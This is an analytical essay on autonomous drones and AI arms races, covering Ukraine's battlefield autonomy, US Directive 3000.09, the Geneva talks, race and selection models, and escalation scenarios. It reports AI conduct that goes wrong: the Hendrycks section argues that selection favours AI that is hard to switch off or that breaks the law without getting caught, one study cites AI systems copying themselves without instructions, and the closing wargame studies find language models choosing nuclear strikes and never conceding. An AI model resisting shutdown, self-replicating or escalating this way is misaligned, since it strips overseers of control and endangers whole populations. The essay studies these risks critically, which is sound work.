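Two pressures are moving the steps from the pilot to the drone. One is electronic warfare, in which each side broadcasts radio noise to cut the link between the other side's pilots and their drones. A drone that loses its link close to the target needs software only for the last few hundred metres. If the link fails earlier, the drone also has to navigate and search by itself. If there is no link from the start, nobody can confirm the target, so the drone must either attack something that a person chose before launch or select a target itself. Makarchuk said in 2025 that his organisation was assuming that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones.

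Armies can counter jamming without autonomy, though. In 2024 Russia began attaching drones to long optical fibres, which carry video and commands and aren't affected by radio noise. It used them in retaking most of the territory that Ukraine had seized in the Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre turned out far more effective than AI targeting. So for at least a year, the pressure of war favoured a weapon that kept a person in control. But the cable has drawbacks, and both sides have kept working on autonomy.

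The other pressure is the shortage of skilled pilots. A Russian unit called Rubicon deliberately targets Ukraine's. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in as little as 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, so an army can replace lost pilots faster. If one person could also run several attacks at once, the army would need fewer pilots. Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, Alex Bornyakov, based his argument on population, saying that Ukraine can't keep sending people the way Russia can.

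Replacing frontline soldiers with machines reduces the number of people an army needs by less than the number it withdraws. As Kirichenko notes, people still have to repair, maintain and redeploy the machines, so the army can still depend on a large workforce behind the front.

### Predictions for 2027

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" from controlling drones and from deciding what they attack. The prediction is easy to meet because partial removal is enough. With a few weeks to go, he is right about control, since a drone that steers itself through the final approach has partly replaced its pilot. He is right about decisions only if a handful of reported cases count as partial removal.

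In September 2026, Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly that the war in Ukraine had to end before AI began to direct combat autonomously, which he said could happen as soon as the following year (Liutikov, 2026, *Nam potriben myr*, "We need peace"). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) repeated the warning in late October. Zelenskyy was arguing for peace, so his warning is partly an appeal and not just a forecast.

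People closer to the engineering give a range of dates. In spring 2026, Walrus expected more use of fully autonomous drones by late 2027. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's new AI centre, said in April 2026 that tightly integrated hardware and software could secure the front lines within three to five years. It seems plausible that some units will fairly routinely use drones that pick their own targets in 2027. It seems unlikely that any army will mostly fight that way by then, given how often the software was still missing tanks in spring 2026.

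Tsvok also denies that Ukraine is trying to build killer robots. "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield," he told Gatopoulos and Arhirova. CSIS describes a long-term aim of automating everything except the decision to engage. Some pilots agree, including one who told Kirichenko that AI should help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat.

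These statements are probably sincere, but efficiency is a weak safeguard, because an army that keeps a person in the loop to win more battles would have the same reason to remove that person if doing so won more. Tsvok said in the same interview that Ukraine needs to make decisions faster than the enemy, and called AI a matter of survival.

### The American directive

The best-known national rule is US Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 version allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapons pass rigorous testing. It doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. A commander who sends out a drone to destroy any tank within a certain area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the area and the hour. In a letter to Hegseth about the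 directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) counts limits on where a weapon operates and a way to end its use among the protections.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior approval for certain weapons before development and again before fielding. As of 2019 no weapon had had to go through this review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no programme had both enough autonomy and the potential to kill, or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which would be common in an arms race.

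The directive binds only the Defense Department. As Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out, it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones. Excluding unarmed drones might raise difficulties when one chooses targets for an armed drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

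On 5 June 2026, in a memorandum on adopting AI faster, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or reduce human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update, since people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

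Outsiders can verify very little of this. The Pentagon does the testing itself and has said little about how it applies the review to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would also make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests. American lawmakers could use such reports to check whether their own military follows its rules, but the reports wouldn't reassure Russia or China, which would have to trust the Pentagon's account.

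### The talks in Geneva

Only an international agreement could bind all the rivals, and none exists. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News reported that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

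*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. American and Russian diplomats had apparently worked together earlier to get key provisions on control removed from the text, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *1680. dzień wojny* (Fiszer and Fiszer, 2026), an article in the Polish weekly Polityka. Most countries at the conference supported work towards a treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons would have the most to give up.

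Compliance would be hard to verify even if they agreed. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. CSIS describes Ukrainian autonomy modules as small chips with embedded software that fit many kinds of drone. Their makers encrypt the software so that Russia can't copy it from captured drones, which would also stop inspectors from reading it. A state could also pass an inspection and install different software the next day. Inspectors might learn more from test records and mission logs, but an army would be reluctant to share them during a war.

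### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies can use their contracts to limit how their models are used. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with coercive measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented.

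The dispute shows that a company can refuse, but that refusing can be expensive. Such a limit binds only the company and its customer, and the customer can look for a supplier with fewer objections. A company could check requests for breaches if the model ran on its own servers, but on a closed military network it would mostly have to trust the customer or negotiate a right to audit.

The limits AI companies set matter most for large language models, which an army might use to analyse intelligence or plan operations. They have much less effect on drones. Many Ukrainian developers don't need an AI company's permission, because they start from open-source vision software, train it on their own footage and run it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

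## Why competition favours handing over control

In the scenario's third step, competition pushes states to hand over control of their weapons even though they would rather keep people in charge. This could happen in two ways. A state may delegate because it fears that its rival is about to do the same. Or armies may keep buying whatever worked last time, and so end up with more self-directed weapons if those work better, even if nobody planned it or feared a rival.

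Fear of a rival and satisfaction with existing weapons need different remedies. Reliable information about the rival's weapons might calm a frightened government, but it wouldn't change which weapons an army reorders because it is satisfied with them.

### Delegating out of fear

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between keeping a person in charge of every attack and letting machines pick the targets. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

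| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. A does better by delegating in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

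The game changes if each 4 becomes a 2, which would be realistic if delegating had dangers of its own that outweighed the military gain, such as drones that attack their own side. Each state then prefers to keep people in charge as long as it expects the other to do so, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A, and delegating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. So A holds back only if p is above one half. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint could still delegate because neither trusts the other enough.

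*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. A project to build it could provoke rivals into attacking first, escape its makers' control, or give whoever ran it too much power at home. A state that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody raced. The paper also suggests that states could monitor each other, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

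The argument doesn't carry over well to drones. Drones improve gradually, and Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals can keep up with gradual improvements. A state that makes its drones slightly more autonomous is therefore not taking an obviously enormous risk, so it has less reason to hold back. Restraint would also be much harder to verify. During a war, the scores are probably closer to those of the prisoner's dilemma.

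In peacetime, restraint is easier than it appears in the table, because states make this choice every year and each can respond to what the other did last time, provided it can find out what that was.

### How much safety a race leaves

The table allows only two choices, but an army can give up control gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would go. The model was designed for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but according to the paper it also fits other arms races.

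Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

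Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

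s = µ/(e × n)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5, and the risk is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 50% to zero. Halving µ instead, so that skill counts for less compared with cutting corners, raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

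More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams each know their own capability, and it is also 67% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. This is a reason against sharing facts about capability, but it doesn't show that a state would become more reckless if it learned that its rival had kept its precautions.

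To apply the model to drones, one can read s as the amount of human control an army keeps. The risk then depends heavily on how much an army gains by removing people, compared with how much it gains from better drones and tactics. The success of fibre-optic drones, which kept a pilot in control, suggests that removing people hasn't been the main way to win.

The model probably overstates the pressure because it has a single race with a single winner, whereas an army with the second-best drones can still fight. It may also understate the pressure, because Armstrong and colleagues leave out rivals that would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory. Such hatred is plausible in a total war. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that actors may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat.

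### Copying what wins

Copying doesn't require any fear. An army buys several kinds of drone, notices which ones hit the most targets and orders more of those. This counts as selection under three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: the drones differ from one another.
- Inheritance: new drones resemble the designs that their makers copied.
- Unequal success: some designs get more copies than others.

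Nothing in this list mentions genes, or requires that anybody intend the result. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the size of the change from one generation to the next:

mean change in z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, such as how much of an attack a drone carries out by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. w is the number of copies of each drone in the next round of orders, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when drones with more of the trait are copied more. Δz is the difference in z between the new copies and the original, and E is the average over the original drones.

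Suppose an army has equal numbers of two drone designs, one with z = 0.2 and the other with z = 0.6, so the average z is 0.4. It orders one new drone for each of the first design and three for each of the second. Then w̄ is 2, the covariance is 0.2, and the first term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The average z rises to 0.5, although the army may only have wanted more hits.

The second term includes engineers' deliberate changes. If manufacturers made every new drone 0.1 less autonomous, for example by requiring confirmation from the pilot, the second term would be −0.1 and the average would stay at 0.4. If they made every new drone 0.2 less autonomous, the average would fall to 0.3 even though the army still preferred the more autonomous design. So people can cancel out selection if they keep working against it, but manufacturers that want orders have a reason to push in the same direction as selection.

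The Price equation is true by definition for any population, so it isn't evidence that autonomy will spread. Researchers still have to find out whether the more autonomous designs get more orders.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that autonomous units make up 5% of what an army buys, and that the odds of its buying one rather than a piloted unit grow by 20% with each procurement cycle. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1/19. For a share of 95% they must reach 19, which is 361 times as much. The number of cycles is therefore

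t = ln 361 / ln 1.2 ≈ 32

If the odds grow by only 5% per cycle, it takes about 121 cycles.

The share rises slowly at first, by less than one percentage point in the first cycle, and is only about 12% after five. Around the midpoint, it rises by about 4.5 points per cycle, because selection works fastest when the two kinds are evenly mixed. Someone who looked only at the early cycles could easily conclude that little was changing.

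The number of years depends on how long each cycle lasts. If an army reorders every three months, 32 cycles take 8 years and 121 take about 30. If it reorders every two years, the same numbers of cycles take 64 and 242 years. A war that shortens the cycle could therefore matter as much as one that makes autonomy more useful.

The example assumes a constant advantage, which is unlikely. Jamming would increase it, while camouflage and decoys would reduce it. Piloted drones may also improve, as they did with optical fibre. The example also assumes that factories can make as many autonomous units as the army wants, and that nobody steps in. If a friendly-fire accident led commanders to halve the odds once, that would undo slightly less than four cycles of growth, and the share would then rise again at the old rate. To keep it down, a government would have to remove the advantage, for instance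 by refusing to pay for hits that no person had approved.

### Hendrycks's argument

So far, selection has only spread a feature that armies find useful. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will also change what AI systems are like, and that the most influential ones will be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense.

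The first of the argument's two premises is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since there will be many different AI agents, developers build new ones from old designs and data, and users adopt some more than others. AI generations could be very short, because a program can be copied and changed in moments.

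The other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. Suppose one AI system is easy to switch off, while another has become so involved in daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos. Operators will more often switch off the easy one, so systems of the other kind become more common. Or suppose a company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's agent has more options and will generally do better. In both cases, people make every decision but still end up with systems that are harder to control.

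Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion using rules that its engineers could inspect. Later programs such as AlphaZero taught themselves to play, and their reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers hadn't expected. This history is fair evidence for the first premise, because developers gave up understanding in exchange for performance. It is weaker evidence for the second, because a system that nobody understands is not necessarily selfish.

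*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked why Hendrycks relied on a verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. The complaint is reasonable, because although Hendrycks mentions the Price equation, whether selection favours AIs depends on the sizes of its two terms, which a verbal argument can't establish.

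### Breeding and going feral

The most detailed criticism comes from two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, AI is domesticated, and selection favours whatever people want.

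Boudry and Friederich therefore think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, but then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They add that AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection works mostly on small random variations within separate family lines.

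They also deny that competition always erodes safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and security failures revealed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas the people a drone attacks have no say in which drones the enemy buys. An army cares about accidents that kill its own soldiers, so competition might make weapons safer for their owners but not for anyone else.

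Boudry and Friederich concede that if a military selects the most lethal AI systems, they count as domesticated but aren't safe. Up to the outbreak of war, the drone scenario requires only lethal machines that serve their owners. So the domestication argument does little to weaken the scenario's third step, though it is strong against Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI.

The argument is weaker at its last step, in which machines come to preserve themselves. An attack drone that explodes on its only flight does nothing to preserve itself, and armies order more of the design because it explodes reliably, so selection works against self-preservation. For a reusable scout drone, an army would select designs that avoid being shot down, but dodging missiles is very different from resisting being switched off.

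Both sides of the debate agree that selfishness would probably evolve if AI systems escaped from domestication, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and energy. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which a military tries to breed the perfect soldier by walling in millions of robots. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to build more of their own kind.

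People disagree about how close anything like this is. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that ecosystem scenarios are further away than *Evolvable AI* suggests.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions.

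In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He thinks AI systems have no drives beyond what people programmed into them, and that if nobody asks them anything, "they'll just sit there impassively". Some of his readers replied that AI agents already pursue goals for an hour or more at a time. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

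For weapons, Müller and colleagues seem to have the better case on testing. A breeder who gets one vicious litter can try again, but if ten thousand armed drones run the same software, a rare fault could affect all of them at once. Boudry's caution about the danger of going feral seems right for drones. A language model can copy itself onto another computer, but a drone can't copy its motors and battery, so drones would need a factory that ran without people before they could evolve by themselves.

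### Ukraine's points for hits

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme gives units points for confirmed hits, which they exchange for equipment in an online store, Brave1 Market, so success in battle directly determines who gets more weapons. Soldiers upload video of each strike to Delta, the battlefield information system, and specialists at Brave1 check it (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. This doesn't show how much the points contributed, because Ukraine may also have flown more drones.

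Mukhina (2026) reported for Euromaidan Press that the store offers 1,800 items and delivers those in stock in about eight days. Units have ordered more than $2 billion of equipment there. National Guard units alone had accumulated over 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to the state news agency Ukrinform's *Natshvardiia nakopychyla na Brave1 Market ponad 1,7 miliona baliv* (2026). That makes each point worth about $115.

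The programme selects among both units and drone models. A unit with more confirmed hits can order more drones, which gives it the chance to score more hits. Units spend their points on the models they think work best, so the makers of those models have more money to build and improve them.

This could favour some kinds of autonomy. Suppose that a drone costs $500 and that software for the final approach adds $150, the higher of the two estimates for a simple system. By CSIS's figures, the software might raise the success rate from 15% to 75%, which would cut the cost of a hit from about $3,300 to about $870. By Kirichenko's more modest figures, success would rise from 40% to 80%, and the cost would fall from $1,250 to about $810. Either way, a unit that wants points should buy the software. But this software only follows a target that a pilot has marked, so the result can't be extended to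 drones that choose their own targets.

For those drones, the rules may even have the opposite effect. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send back video of what it hit, so its unit would earn nothing unless another drone filmed the strike. The programme rewards soldiers for hits they can prove, which isn't quite the same as rewarding them for helping to win the war. As Averre notes, a hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target.

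The programme doesn't select the goals of machines. No drone receives the points or decides what to buy with them, and a drone that had survival as a goal would not be copied more for that reason. Battlefield video helps train AI systems, so successful strikes can influence the next version of a drone's software, but engineers can choose which videos to use and test the new software before they release it.

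Officials can also change what counts as success. On 4 December 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for hitting jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones as for hitting slower, piston-engined Shahed-type drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, with the ministry acting as the breeder. A ministry could also use this power to favour human control, for example by awarding more points for strikes that a person had approved, although it might not want to in a desperate war.

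### Do states that hold back disappear?

History only partly supports the Darwinian argument sometimes made for arms races, that states which fall behind will not survive. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that states have rarely disappeared since 1945. Many of those lost were small German and Italian states that became parts of larger ones. Losing half of all states over about 130 years is a rate of roughly half a per cent per year. At that rate, the death of states could hardly change what armies look like within a few decades.

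Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, also thought that few states cease to exist. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that competition makes states alike partly because they imitate whichever is most successful. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, Japan and the other major powers on the continent copied its military staff system without having to be conquered first.

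Competition therefore selects only weakly among states, though it can select quickly among weapons. A Ukrainian unit can replace one model of drone with another in about eight days, and a foreign army can copy the better model without any state collapsing. For most states, then, it is an exaggeration to say that survival requires handing over control. A state that keeps people in charge might lose some battles, or even a war, and still exist afterwards.

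Governments prepare for rare disasters, and the low average death rate of states won't reassure a state that borders a stronger enemy. The low rate therefore weakens the claim that restraint is fatal much more than the claim that governments will believe it is.

Imitation doesn't always favour autonomy. Armies copy what seemed to work in the last war, which could be a drone that a pilot controls through an optical fibre. In peacetime they have little evidence apart from exercises, manufacturers' demonstrations and other countries' wars, so they might copy autonomous weapons that aren't better or reject ones that are.

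Armies have also abandoned weapons that their rivals had. At least 15 countries developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, and these weapons have since become taboo, though Hendrycks and colleagues say that some states still run programmes. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them, while armies find drones useful every day.

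### Selection for curiosity

Competition might favour autonomy without favouring curiosity, which the scenario also requires. An army sees only what a drone does, not how its maker trained it, so curiosity can spread only if it leads to behaviour that the army rewards.

The quadrotor experiment by Malczyk and colleagues gives a rough idea of how military orders could select for or against curiosity. In simulated corridors, the version trained with an exploration reward discovered about 46% more of its surroundings than the version trained without one, but reached the target about 1% less often. If an army ordered drones in proportion to the targets they reached, the exploring version would slowly disappear. If it ordered them in proportion to the area they discovered, the exploring version would go from a 5% share to 95% in about 16 cycles. Curiosity might therefore spread among scouts and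 die out among attack drones.

Points for hits would reward scouting only indirectly, when a scout helped another drone find its target. A programmer could also write a fixed search pattern that covered the ground just as well, and selection would then favour good searching without favouring curiosity.

Even among scouts, this kind of selection would mostly spread frozen controllers that have learned to look around. A drone design whose controllers kept experimenting in the field would have to win more orders despite losing drones to failed experiments. An army can retrain its controllers at a base instead, so competition seems more likely to select against such designs than for them.

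## How a war between automated forces could become total and hard to stop

Armies full of autonomous weapons could still fight small wars and end them by treaty. The scenario's fourth step requires a war that grows until states are attacking each other's whole societies, and that nobody manages to stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of how this could happen. The paper sorts possible routes to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, meant to kill. In the route that involves states, governments mean to kill their enemies, but nobody means to kill everyone. The paper presents this story as a possibility that people can avoid and doesn't estimate its probability.

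### From weaker trade to a war without people

In the story, robots take over much of mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power makes imported energy less important. Countries need each other less, so each comes to see the others as expendable and expects to be seen the same way. They prepare for war, which raises tensions and leads to more preparation.

This matters only if trade helps keep the peace, and the historical record on that is mixed. Britain was the largest buyer of German exports in 1913, and a year later the two countries were at war. Dependence on trade can even contribute to war, as when Japan attacked in 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. Drones also haven't made countries self-sufficient so far, since Ukraine's drone industry relies on Chinese parts. The trade argument is probably the weakest part of the scenario, but the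 rest could happen without it.

Drones then replace soldiers, and AI systems take over from the operators until they control fleets of tens of millions. Today, a pilot struggles to control more than five drones. The scenario also requires automation to make leaders more willing to fight. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) mention studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more willingly when they can rely on autonomous systems. A partial precedent is the Obama administration's argument in 2011 that it could keep bombing Libya without approval from Congress, partly because American forces faced so little risk.

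But a leader who loses only a machine also has less reason to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike because, he said, killing 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An automated system would have treated the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crew only if someone had thought to program it that way.

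Next in the story, leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their defence policies and program them into the drones as red lines. If the other state crosses one, the fleet attacks without waiting for an order. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this might appeal to them. A threat is more believable if the person making it has given up the option of backing down. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, provided the other driver sees it.

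A state would therefore have to announce its red lines, and its rival could then do anything just short of them. This is a good reason to keep red lines vague, but vagueness is hard to write into software. The closest precedent for automated retaliation is probably Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

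In the story, each violation triggers a counterattack that crosses a deeper red line. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each side responds. If A and B both answer every attack with one 1.5 times as large, the tenth response is about 58 times the size of the original attack. If B instead answers with attacks 0.6 times as large, each full exchange multiplies the violence by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the fighting dies down. So one side's restraint can be enough to stop the escalation. Critch and Tsimerman assume that the automated policies are "overly zealous", which produces the cascade. Policies could be overly zealous by mistake, for example if both sides intend to respond in kind but overestimate the damage they have suffered by 30%. Each full exchange would then multiply the violence by 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69.

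The leaders find the process difficult to reverse, and trying makes them look weak. Something similar happened on 1 August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army only against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that the army couldn't change its plan, which also called for attacking France.

At the end of the story, the machines keep fighting while people die, until almost nobody is left. The story doesn't explain what kills these people. Drones that fight other drones along a border don't wipe out a population. For that to happen, somebody would have to make cities, power stations or food supplies the drones' targets, or the states would have to use other weapons.

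### Escalation faster than leaders can confer

Suppose a scout drone from A strays into B, and both fleets have red lines like those in the story. The drones fly at 150 km/h, or 2.5 km a minute, and the software takes two seconds to choose each response. The times in the table are invented but not extreme.

| Time | The fleets | The leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | B's interceptors destroy the scout | Neither government knows |
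| 5 minutes | A's drones hit the interceptors' launch site, 10 km inside B | Duty officers read the first reports |
| 25 minutes | B's drones hit a depot 50 km inside A | Ministers are on the phone |
| 45 minutes | A's drones are flying towards a base 150 km inside B | Each leader has gathered some advisers |
| 85 minutes | A's drones hit the base | The advisers are discussing whether the scout strayed by accident |
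| 2 hours | Further attacks are on their way | The first message reaches the other leader |

The software spends a total of eight seconds on its four decisions, and flying takes up almost all the remaining time, so faster computers would hardly change the timeline. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to keep up because nobody has to approve the next attack.

Leaders may want much longer than two hours. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That is about 30 times as long as the four rounds of fighting in the table.

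A simple remedy would be for both fleets to wait an hour before any attack more than 10 km deep. B's drones would then set off for the depot 65 minutes after the incident, and B's leader, who has had advisers in the room since minute 45, could cancel the attack. But drones waiting on the ground are easy targets. A state would probably accept the delay only if it believed its rival had accepted it too.

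### A market crash and a false alarm

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of that in the next twenty. Trading programs contributed to the fall by reacting to each other's sales. Each program was following its own rules, and nobody intended the result. Grey and Segerie, who note that some shares briefly sold for one cent, compare the crash to what autonomous weapons might do to each other.

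A war would be harder to stop than the market crash. An exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades. Two armies at war have no authority above them that can pause the fighting, and deaths can't be reversed. Low prices also attract buyers, who push them up again, while a damaged army may attract further attacks. But the comparison exaggerates how fast a war would move, because a trading program can react within milliseconds and a drone has to fly to its target.

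On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

Petrov, who is often cited to show what would be lost without human judgment, couldn't have launched anything himself. His job was to pass warnings on, and his superiors might have doubted this one too. A programmer could also have written his main reason into the software as a rule to ignore very small attacks. Mistakes that nobody foresaw are harder to deal with, and one officer's good decision is little evidence of how often people judge them correctly. The stray scout in the table differs from Petrov's case because the drone really did cross the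 border, so an officer would have to judge why it did.

### Language models as national leaders

Besides using fixed rules, governments could automate escalation by asking language models how to respond to an attack. Researchers have tested how the models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes 150 games run with five models that are now obsolete. In each game, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack.

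All five models escalated at the start and built up their armies. In games that began without a conflict, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, which came to more than one per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. A later experiment with 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

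In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce the escalation. They repeated the game that starts without a conflict, with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ten runs per setting. A nuclear action added 60 points to the score, and a step towards peace subtracted 2. The average score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they made the model's answers less random, and to 2.76 when they told it to think about de-escalation before acting. That instruction also eliminated nuclear actions.

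Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. This is a lot to conclude from one small model, especially since they didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much calmer, a commander who wanted aggressive advice could probably get it just as easily.

In Payne's 21 games, which ran for 329 turns in all, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear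 weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

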